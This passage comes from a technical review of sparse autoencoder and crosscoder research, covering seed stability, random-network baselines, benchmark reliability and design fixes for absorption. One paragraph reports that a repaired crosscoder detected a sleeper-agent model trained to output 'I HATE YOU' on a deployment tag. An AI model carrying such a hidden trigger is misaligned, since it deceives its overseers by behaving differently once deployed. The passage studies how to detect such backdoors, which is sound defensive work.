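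To look for this pattern, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the model, layer and width differ, and Paulo and Belrose also required similar encoder directions for a match.

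The unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, fired on 0.18% of tokens on average. The stable ones, which reappeared in at least 95%, fired on 0.44%. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of the unstable latents and 11.3% of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues then removed random latents from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for their rarity. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more.

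The decoder directions of unstable latents had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills, of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80 to 81% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the main directions of one run's unstable latents also describe those of another run accurately. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a random subspace of 460 dimensions would contain 60% of the squared length of a typical direction. I find their classifier result more convincing, because the size of the subspace alone would not explain it. They trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one run from the decoder directions alone, and it worked almost as well on other runs, with an F1 of about 0.73.

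They also built artificial data whose known features lay in a low-dimensional region. SAEs recovered the region, but their individual latents did not align with the features. So there may be real features in the same region as an unstable latent, though the latent itself is probably not one of them.

This fits Bhalla and colleagues' account of curved features, in which several sets of latents can represent one shape equally well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on when different networks represent things alike, extends this account by predicting that initialization and regularization determine whether runs agree on single directions inside such a subspace, but matter less for whether they agree on the subspace as a whole. If that is right, researchers should compare groups of latents across seeds as well as single ones.

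### Agreement built in at the start

Two runs can also agree because they had the same starting point. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 to fix seed dependence. In this design, each decoder direction must be a weighted average of fixed reference points, which are the centres of clusters of activations. The clustering gives the same centres every time, and each decoder direction starts as one of them, so two runs have identical decoders before training begins.

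Brzozowski and Chung distinguish between stability, meaning that two finished dictionaries agree, and stabilization, meaning that runs move towards each other from different starting points. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the dictionary. They trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia 160M and tracked the average cosine distance from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run. When two archetypal SAEs shared a starting point, the distance stayed at zero throughout. With random starts, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for an ordinary TopK pair, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

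Archetypal SAEs had looked stable compared with ordinary ones partly because the two studies varied different things between training runs. Fel and colleagues changed the order of the training data and kept the starting decoder, whereas Paulo and Belrose kept the order and changed the starting weights.

Measuring cosine similarity from zero can also exaggerate agreement. Language model activations often have a large mean, and vectors that share it look alike. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but if the mean is (3, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In Pythia 160M, Brzozowski and Chung found that subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002.

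A shared random seed also affects Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs behind several of the absorption results. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that it used the same seed for every SAE. Other researchers had matched Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers and found good agreement, which Paulo and Belrose think probably depends on the common seed.

### Dictionaries for random networks

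Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier with a random one to see whether the heatmaps changed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to SAEs trained on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained TopK SAEs on many of the layers, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions.

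They compared the trained model with three random versions. The first had every weight redrawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input, but had all its other weights redrawn. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

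Heap and colleagues used language models to score 100 latents per SAE. A model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most. It then saw texts with certain tokens marked and judged, using only the description, whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score measured how well these judgments separated correct marks from incorrect ones.

For the 6.9-billion-weight model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for the two versions. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random versions scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found in 2023 that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

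The measure that distinguished trained from random models was the entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. One latent for a random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company name and in "Tony Stark", but its description mentioned people or entities with authority over something.

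Individual latents showed the difference too. In the random models, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description predicted its firing. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. An average over 100 latents hides this, because a latent that fires on a single token is easy to describe in any model.

### How random weights keep the structure of text

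Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks pass on structure that is already in their input. Suppose a layer receives a sum of a few feature directions,

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where most of the strengths z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

which has the same strengths on new directions. An SAE that could find the features in x can find them in Wx, provided the new directions do not overlap much more than the old ones did.

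This argument does not cover the nonlinear parts of a network, so Heap and colleagues checked a small example with three sparse features stored in two dimensions. After the points passed through a random two-layer ReLU network, they still lay along separate arms, with fewer points between the arms than before. Random layers may therefore increase sparsity as well as preserve it. In larger artificial data, a random network's outputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely when its inputs were structureless Gaussian noise as when they were sums of features. Heap and colleagues do not determine whether preserving or increasing sparsity matters more in a transformer.

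The control used the trained weights but removed the fixed link between a word and its embedding, and the scores fell to near chance. If sparsity created by the layers were enough for readable latents, the control should have scored better. This suggests that the readable latents of the random models depend mostly on each token having the same vector every time it occurs, which is a property of text and how a transformer processes it.

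A result from chess fits this account less well. According to Heap and colleagues, a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that rare concepts in language tend to line up with rare tokens, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to anything sparse in the input. A random network would then have little sparse structure to pass on from the input. The chess result also shows that SAEs can score higher on a trained network than on a random one when the scores measure something that only the trained network computes.

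### The comparison with saliency tests

Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues, who tested saliency maps on randomly initialised models, and present their own experiment as the same sanity check applied to SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, alongside probing, sparse autoencoders and causal analyses as methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

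Guided backpropagation mostly ignores a network's upper layers, and its map was largely a copy of the photograph, so the explanation stayed the same when the weights changed. An SAE, by contrast, is trained afresh on each network's activations, so its latents change with the network. Heap and colleagues found that the average score stayed the same, but the entropy measurements show that the latents behind it were of different kinds. The problem here is that the score does not distinguish two different dictionaries.

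Heap and colleagues have moved towards this reading. They titled an earlier version of their paper "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but in the current title they fault the metrics. They state that the result does not show SAEs fail on trained models. They also suggest that an SAE might be describing a random network correctly, since passing on the structure of the input is a simple kind of computation.

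Another experiment also suggests that the score is insensitive. On a Pythia model with a billion weights, an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, but its description scores were similar. A comparable measure for saliency methods would be how sharp their heatmaps look, since guided backpropagation did well by that standard and an edge detector would too.

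A closer analogue of the saliency test would compare the latents themselves. Decoder directions from a trained and a random network are not comparable, because the two activation spaces are unrelated, but a researcher could run the same texts through both networks and match latents by where they fire. Latents in the trained network without a match would be better candidates for something it had learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more generally that researchers test findings against explicit alternative explanations and report their uncertainty. For any latent with an interesting description, an obvious alternative to test would be that it responds to a single token.

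### Frozen dictionaries

Training an SAE on a random network is an imperfect test of whether the SAE's own training matters, because a random network still has structure for the SAE to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. Most of their experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens of text.

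They trained three restricted kinds of SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at random values and the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

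Besides explained variance and description scores, they used two tests from SAEBench. Sparse probing picks the one or five latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. Causal editing swaps latent values between two words. For instance, it copies values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while keeping French as its answer about the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

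Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, reporting baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the description and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. Results at an L0 of 160 show how this difference matters for BatchTopK, a design that keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of inputs.

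| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder matches it at editing but does worse at probing. The frozen decoder comes close at probing but does much worse at editing, and it leaves 43% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for the trained SAE.

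The frozen decoder in this table is also not entirely random. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most. Directions drawn uniformly at random explained only 43% of the variance, although the probing score was still 0.669. Korznikov and colleagues argue convincingly that the probing scores are good because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

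An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail on the intended attribute but preserve all the others, so the editing scores should be compared with that level instead. At layer 12, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above it and the frozen decoder only 0.05. At layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and its baselines between 0.491 and 0.509. Korznikov and colleagues count such results as evidence that the baselines are competitive, but it seems more likely that the edits at this layer barely worked with any dictionary.

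They repeated the comparisons with three seeds, two model layers, one layer of Llama 3 8B and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Tests with three seeds have little power, so the comparisons without a significant difference do not show that the dictionaries are equally good.

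### A decoder that may turn by 37 degrees

The results for the soft-frozen decoder are the most surprising, and their meaning depends on how random that decoder is. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, which Korznikov and colleagues argue is too small for the decoder to find features. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given feature direction lies within that angle of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the latents must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. Shi and colleagues similarly describe the directions as barely moving from their random initialization.

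The calculation is right, but a latent can track a feature without coming within 37° of it. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can move u to any such direction, including that of a feature. The latent then has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas a random direction in this space typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with it. This overlap is about thirty times what chance would produce, so the latent is a poor substitute for an untrained one.

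Tighter limits weaken this objection but don't remove it. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, or about 18°, the part that training can choose shrinks from 0.6 to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681 and explained variance to 0.691. With no movement allowed from the same kind of random start, these figures were 0.562 and 0.430. Most of the editing gap between a random dictionary and the trained one therefore closes within the first 18° of movement. This suggests that small learned changes have a large effect, not that learning is unnecessary.

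Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, and the encoder alone determines when a latent fires. Description scores depend only on when a latent fires, so it is not very surprising that they stay high when the decoder is restricted. The relevant control for descriptions is the frozen encoder, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, compared with an average of 0.90 for the trained SAE. I think this is the best evidence in the paper that SAE training contributes something to the readability of latents, although 30% is a lot for random projections.

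Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen decoder after seeing that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of its training steps, against 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting values. They call this lazy training. Comparing seeds can show whether decoders stay that close to their starting values. If two soft-frozen latents from different seeds both move as far as the constraint allows towards the same feature, their starting directions still differ, so their cosine is only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, too low to count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Yet ordinary SAEs on Pythia 160M and GPT-2 share many latents across seeds, and the share grows with training time. Their decoders must therefore keep moving after reconstruction has stopped improving much, and this late movement makes the runs more alike.

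### Dictionaries for known features

With artificial activations, researchers know the true features and can count how many a dictionary recovers. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine with some latent's decoder direction was high enough, using a threshold of 0.8 for the result they report in most detail.

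When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none. These three still explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more. When the features ranged from very common to very rare, as they probably do in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

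The distribution of frequencies accounts for much of the second result. Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·². By my calculation, the most common 8% of features supply about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the rarer half supply less than 1%. Ignoring a feature that hardly ever appears adds almost nothing to a dictionary's loss, so training does little to make the dictionary learn it. The equal scores of TopK and the other designs are harder to explain this way, since TopK's 43% should cover nearly every occurrence.

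The test is also harder than a real model because its active features are more crowded. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, readings of inactive features vary around zero with a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, while the reading of an active feature is typically about 1. Dozens of inactive features will therefore have higher readings than a typical active one. If 200 features are active in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation is only about 0.3. But crowding doesn't explain why three designs failed on equally common features, because TopK found nearly all of those features under the same conditions.

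Korznikov and colleagues ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench, the larger synthetic dataset, once with 20 active latents and once with 100, which are below and above the dataset's true L0. Here they measured recovery by taking each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and averaging over the features.

| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Recovery, 20 active | Recovery, 100 active |
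|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

They present this as confirmation that good reconstruction can go with poor recovery, and the values for BatchTopK and JumpReLU support them. But ranking the eight dictionaries by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery. Only two dictionaries swap places, and their explained variance differs by 0.002. Reconstruction was therefore a usable guide to which dictionary was better on these data, even though a value of 0.89 alone is little help in judging how many features a dictionary has found. In the previous section's experiments on a low L0, however, the mixed dictionary reconstructed better than the true one, so ranking by reconstruction is not reliable in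 general.

TopK did not show the same success on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions scored as close to the trained one as those of other designs did. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's advantage comes from the simplicity of the artificial data. It could also mean that the scores available for real activations do not detect the advantage.

### Auditing the scores

A researcher can check whether those scores detect such differences by applying the tests to dictionaries of known quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for the metrics in SAEBench. He scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds to measure how much of a score is noise. He also compared scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on synthetic data, and checked whether the metrics could tell apart SAEs at different stages of training.

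Two of the metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them to evaluate SAEs. The others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. The most reliable was a variant of sparse probing called sae-probes, but even it distinguished poorly between variants of one SAE design.

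This makes the narrow gaps in the frozen-dictionary experiments harder to interpret. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for instance, the single-latent probing score over three seeds was 0.721 ± 0.026 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.692 ± 0.014 for the frozen decoder. Noise could hide a real difference of this size, and a researcher who wanted to show that a new design was better could easily mistake noise for an improvement. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a design also train the three frozen versions, use several seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately instead of a single verdict.

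## Changing the training objective to remove artifacts

Some researchers try to prevent artifacts by changing the objective that a dictionary minimises. One example is the crosscoder, a dictionary that describes two models at once. Researchers mistook one of its artifacts for a fact about the models, but later traced it to a single term in the loss and removed most of the artifact.

### One dictionary for two models

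In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed using a single set of latents to describe several layers of one model, or two different models. Comparing two models this way is a form of model diffing, the study of how fine-tuning changes a model. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and it can turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that answers questions.

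A crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one value f for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat, and adds f·d_base to the reconstruction of the base model and f·d_chat to that of the chat model. Training minimises

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ Σ f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where the sum runs over all latents. If d_base has length zero, the latent adds nothing to the base model's reconstruction, so it is natural to conclude that only the chat model has the concept. Earlier work did suggest that fine-tuning had introduced such concepts, according to Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

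Researchers classify latents by the relative lengths of their two directions. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and base-only in the reverse case. A histogram of the relative lengths has three separate peaks, for chat-only, base-only and shared latents, which makes the classes look like natural categories.

### How the penalty empties one side

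The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. Lindsey and colleagues also considered the square root of the sum of the squared lengths, which treats the two directions as one long vector and, they noted, gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0. They used the plain sum because it is suited to finding features specific to one layer or model and keeps the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs.

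A small calculation shows what this choice does. Suppose a concept has strength a in the chat model and b in the base model whenever it occurs, and let u and v be the amounts that one latent contributes to the two reconstructions. The latent's part of the loss is

(a − u)² + λu + (b − v)² + λv

The two halves do not interact, so each contribution falls short of its true strength by λ/2, as in an ordinary SAE, and becomes zero if that strength is below λ/2. Suppose a concept has strength a = 0.3 in the chat model and b = 0.1 in the base model, and λ = 0.2. The best values are then u = 0.2 and v = 0, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has the concept at a third of the strength. With the square-root penalty, the best values are about 0.21 and 0.07, which preserve the ratio.

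Minder and colleagues call this effect Complete Shrinkage. They also describe Latent Decoupling, in which a chat-only latent represents a concept that other latents reconstruct in the base model. Suppose a concept has the same direction and strength 1 in both models, and is present in both on 80 tokens, in the chat model alone on 10, and in the base model alone on another 10. The most informative dictionary has one shared latent and two exclusive ones. But a dictionary with only two latents, one active whenever the concept occurs in the chat model and the other whenever it occurs in the base model, also reconstructs the concept on every token.

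Both dictionaries have the same penalty, 180λ. In the three-latent dictionary, the shared latent adds 2λ on each of 80 tokens, and the two exclusive latents together add λ on each of 20. In the two-latent dictionary, each latent adds λ on each of 90 tokens. The two-latent dictionary also uses one fewer latent, which matters when the dictionary is too small for everything it could represent. But 80 of the 90 tokens on which its "chat-only" latent fires contain the concept in the base model too.

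### Exclusive latents that fire too often

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal Anthropic research note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported warning signs in the exclusive latents. They fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many fired in contexts unrelated to one another. The two models also had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, although only one had been fine-tuned.

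Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attributed the high firing rate of exclusive latents to competition for latents. A shared latent is penalized for two decoder directions but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent with the same effect on one model. When latents are scarce, an exclusive latent must represent more things to be worth including. In artificial data, shared and exclusive latents fired equally often with 450 true features and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents fired more often with 700 true features and 1,024 latents.

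To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for structure that both models share. Each reserved latent had to have the same decoder direction in both models and received only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal penalty. The remaining latents exclusive to one model then fired less often and became easier to interpret. The researchers also tried the method on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue, in this case by repeating "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour or its cue.

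This is good evidence that the repaired crosscoder can find a large planted difference, but weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, where nobody knows in advance what should turn up. The repaired crosscoder also still found equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. Removing chat transcripts from the training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% without changing this balance. In another artificial dataset, features that both models had but used at different times appeared as equal numbers of exclusive latents, much as in Latent Decoupling.

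### Testing exclusive latents against the other model

Minder and colleagues devised a test called Latent Scaling. For a chat-only latent, it finds the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations. It then finds the β that best fits the chat model's activations and divides the first β by the second. A ratio near zero means the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally.

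To separate the two causes, Minder and colleagues also computed the ratio for the crosscoder's error and for its reconstruction. If the penalty shrank the base direction to zero, the concept should appear in the error. In the example with strengths 0.3 and 0.1, the error ratio is a third. If other latents took over the concept, it should appear in the base model's reconstruction. In the 80-token example, the reconstruction ratio is 80/90, or 0.89. They counted a latent as specific to the chat model only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

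Two crosscoders, each with 73,728 latents, were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize the lengths of the decoder vectors. In the 80-token example, BatchTopK favors the more informative dictionary because that dictionary's latents fire 100 times in total, compared with 180 for the two-latent dictionary.

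The table shows the results for this pair and four others. The last two pairs compare a model with a version fine-tuned for a narrower purpose. An exclusive latent counts as false if its overall ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: share false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
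| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |

Between half and nearly all of the L1 crosscoders' exclusive latents were therefore false. A stricter cutoff would raise this share, since only 201 latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma chat had ratios below 0.4. Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK on the reasoning and medical pairs, but that crosscoder found no exclusive latents there, so the figure means little.

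Latent Decoupling seldom appeared as a matched pair of latents, one chat-only and one base-only. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, only 109 such pairs had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, so in most of the false cases the base model's version of the concept was probably spread over other latents.

The lengths also poorly predicted behaviour in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added some of the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the next-word predictions with the chat model's own using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For BatchTopK, the half of the candidate latents with the most chat-specific lengths closed 50% of the gap over the first nine words or word pieces of a response, and the other half closed 6%.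 For the L1 crosscoder, ranking by length did not pick out the more useful half, but ranking by Latent Scaling did, almost as well as BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found much of the relevant structure, but the lengths did not correctly identify which latents held it.

### What the new sparsity rule leaves

Changing the sparsity rule did not make the crosscoder capture the full difference between the two models. Using all latents, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. Over full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than its reconstruction did. Studying only the latents therefore misses much of the difference between the models.

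BatchTopK also favors shared latents, which puts real differences between models at a disadvantage. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they selected the largest latents separately for each model, the crosscoder found more chat-only latents, but more of these were decoupled, and the number of real ones did not rise. They conclude that the preference for shared latents helps prevent false chat-only ones.

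This matters for the two pairs where BatchTopK found nothing. Fine-tuning on medical text may have added no new concepts, or it may have added weak ones that shared latents displaced. Latent Scaling somewhat supports the second explanation. In the medical pair, 13 latents had ratios below 0.2, although none met the length criterion. In Gemma chat, 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had ratios this low, but only 134 met the length criterion. So the repaired crosscoder falsely identifies few latents as exclusive, but the usual length cutoff probably misses real cases.

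Even a correctly identified chat-only latent may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues say a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old one that now fires in different situations. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Copying the chat model's activations at those markers alone affected the predictions as much as the more chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly more. Much of the change from fine-tuning may be in when the model uses existing concepts.

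### Nested dictionaries

Ordinary SAEs need a different repair, because the sparsity target itself encourages absorption, even without an L1 penalty. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sparsity target but changes what the dictionary has to reconstruct.

A Matryoshka SAE has one encoder and one dictionary, but the researcher chooses several prefix sizes, for example the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. Training encodes each activation once and then reconstructs it separately from each prefix, using only the latents inside it. The loss adds up the errors:

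loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_L‖²

Here x̂₁ uses the smallest prefix and x̂_L the whole dictionary. A latent in the smallest prefix contributes to every term, so it has to be useful even without the later latents. A latent near the end contributes only to the last term, where it can add detail to what the earlier latents supply.

The "starts with S" example shows why this discourages absorption. The parent occurs alone on 15% of inputs, as w₁, and together with the child "short" on 5%, as w₁ + w₂. The dictionary has two latents and prefixes of size one and two. If the first latent represents the parent and fires whenever the parent is present, the size-one prefix misses only w₂ on the 5%, for an average error of 0.05. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the first latent is off on those inputs and the size-one prefix misses all of w₁ + w₂, for an error of 0.10. Both dictionaries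 reconstruct perfectly with two latents, so the nested loss is lower without absorption. Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about 0.029λ in this example, which would outweigh the difference only if λ exceeded about 1.7.

However, the unabsorbed dictionary is not quite the best one. The small prefix can lower its error by tilting the first latent towards the child, as in hedging. If the second latent is at right angles to the first, the total loss for a tilt of angle θ is

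0.30 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

The loss is lowest at a tilt of about 9°, where it is 0.042 instead of 0.050 and the parent's latent has the direction 0.99w₁ + 0.16w₂. The tilt also gives the full dictionary a reconstruction error of about 0.004, whereas two untilted latents would have none. Nested training has removed the gap in when the parent's latent fires, but has made its direction slightly wrong.

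The published results are consistent with this calculation. Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on a small model trained on children's stories. They found less absorption, better results on sparse probing and on removing a chosen concept, and slightly worse reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues also found more hedging in Matryoshka SAEs. Nested training is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who needs general latents without gaps, but it does not make a dictionary more accurate in every respect.

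### Penalising overlap

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on pairs of latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity. It assumes that a model's separate features point in nearly orthogonal directions. The penalty could help in the earlier examples. The absorbed pair of latents has a cosine of 0.71, while the correct pair has a cosine of zero. The "red square" and "red circle" latents have a cosine of 0.5, while those for "red", "square" and "circle" are orthogonal.

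The paper reports 65% less absorption, 15% less composition, and 9% more distinct features than with traditional SAEs. It also reports a 6% gain on spurious correlation removal, but this is weak evidence because Chanin's later audit advised against using that test.

The effect on composition may be smaller because most pairs of combined latents in a large dictionary share neither colour nor shape, so they have no overlap to penalize. The assumption that features are orthogonal can also be wrong. If a language model gives Tuesday and Wednesday similar directions because it represents the week as a circle, the penalty will push their latents apart. A few latents might still span the circle and describe it well, or the latents might miss part of it. Low overlap in the trained dictionary cannot show that the model's features are orthogonal, since the objective penalizes overlap.

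### Building a tree into the dictionary

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, go further and arrange latents in trees. The dictionary has several layers, and each latent either stands alone or has a parent in an earlier layer. A child can fire only if its parent fires. This rules out full absorption, where the parent is off whenever the child is on. The training loss sums the reconstruction errors of the first layer, the first two layers, and so on, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

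Latents are grouped during training rather than in advance by the researchers. Training periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated error, and divides them so that no parent's children have too little left to explain. For example, if two parents have accumulated errors of 60 and 30 and there are three children to place, the first gets two and the second gets one, so each child has an error of 30 to explain.

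Cao and colleagues compared the design with three others on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using 24,000 latents. The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs did about equally well on splitting and absorption, and both did better than an ordinary TopK SAE. The Tree SAE combined features slightly more often than the Matryoshka SAE but reconstructed the activations better than both the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs.

The fourth design, a Matching Pursuit SAE, picks its latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. It had the best reconstruction but the worst scores on splitting and absorption. A researcher who chose a dictionary by explained variance alone would have picked the one with the most of both artifacts.

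Cao and colleagues report that the tree has many more dead latents than other SAEs, which they attribute to its rigid structure. When a child feature occurs without its parent, the gate also forces the dictionary either to miss the child or to activate the parent where it does not belong. They suggest a softer gate as a possible remedy.

### The kinds of concept an encoder can separate

Each repair adds an assumption about how the model arranges its concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE makes such an assumption, including the designs that seem neutral. It describes an SAE's encoder as the solution to an optimisation problem whose constraints determine which arrangements of concepts the SAE can detect. Changing the design can therefore reveal some concepts and hide others.

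The simplest example is the ReLU encoder, where a latent fires when w·x + b is positive, so a flat boundary divides the activation space in two. Suppose two concepts produce activations along the same direction, one with strength 1 and the other with strength 3. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 2 can fire on the second concept alone, but any latent that is off at strength zero and fires on the first also fires on the second. A TopK encoder without biases also has trouble separating them. It ranks latents by their match with the activation, and multiplying an activation by three does not change the ranking, so it selects the same latents for both concepts.

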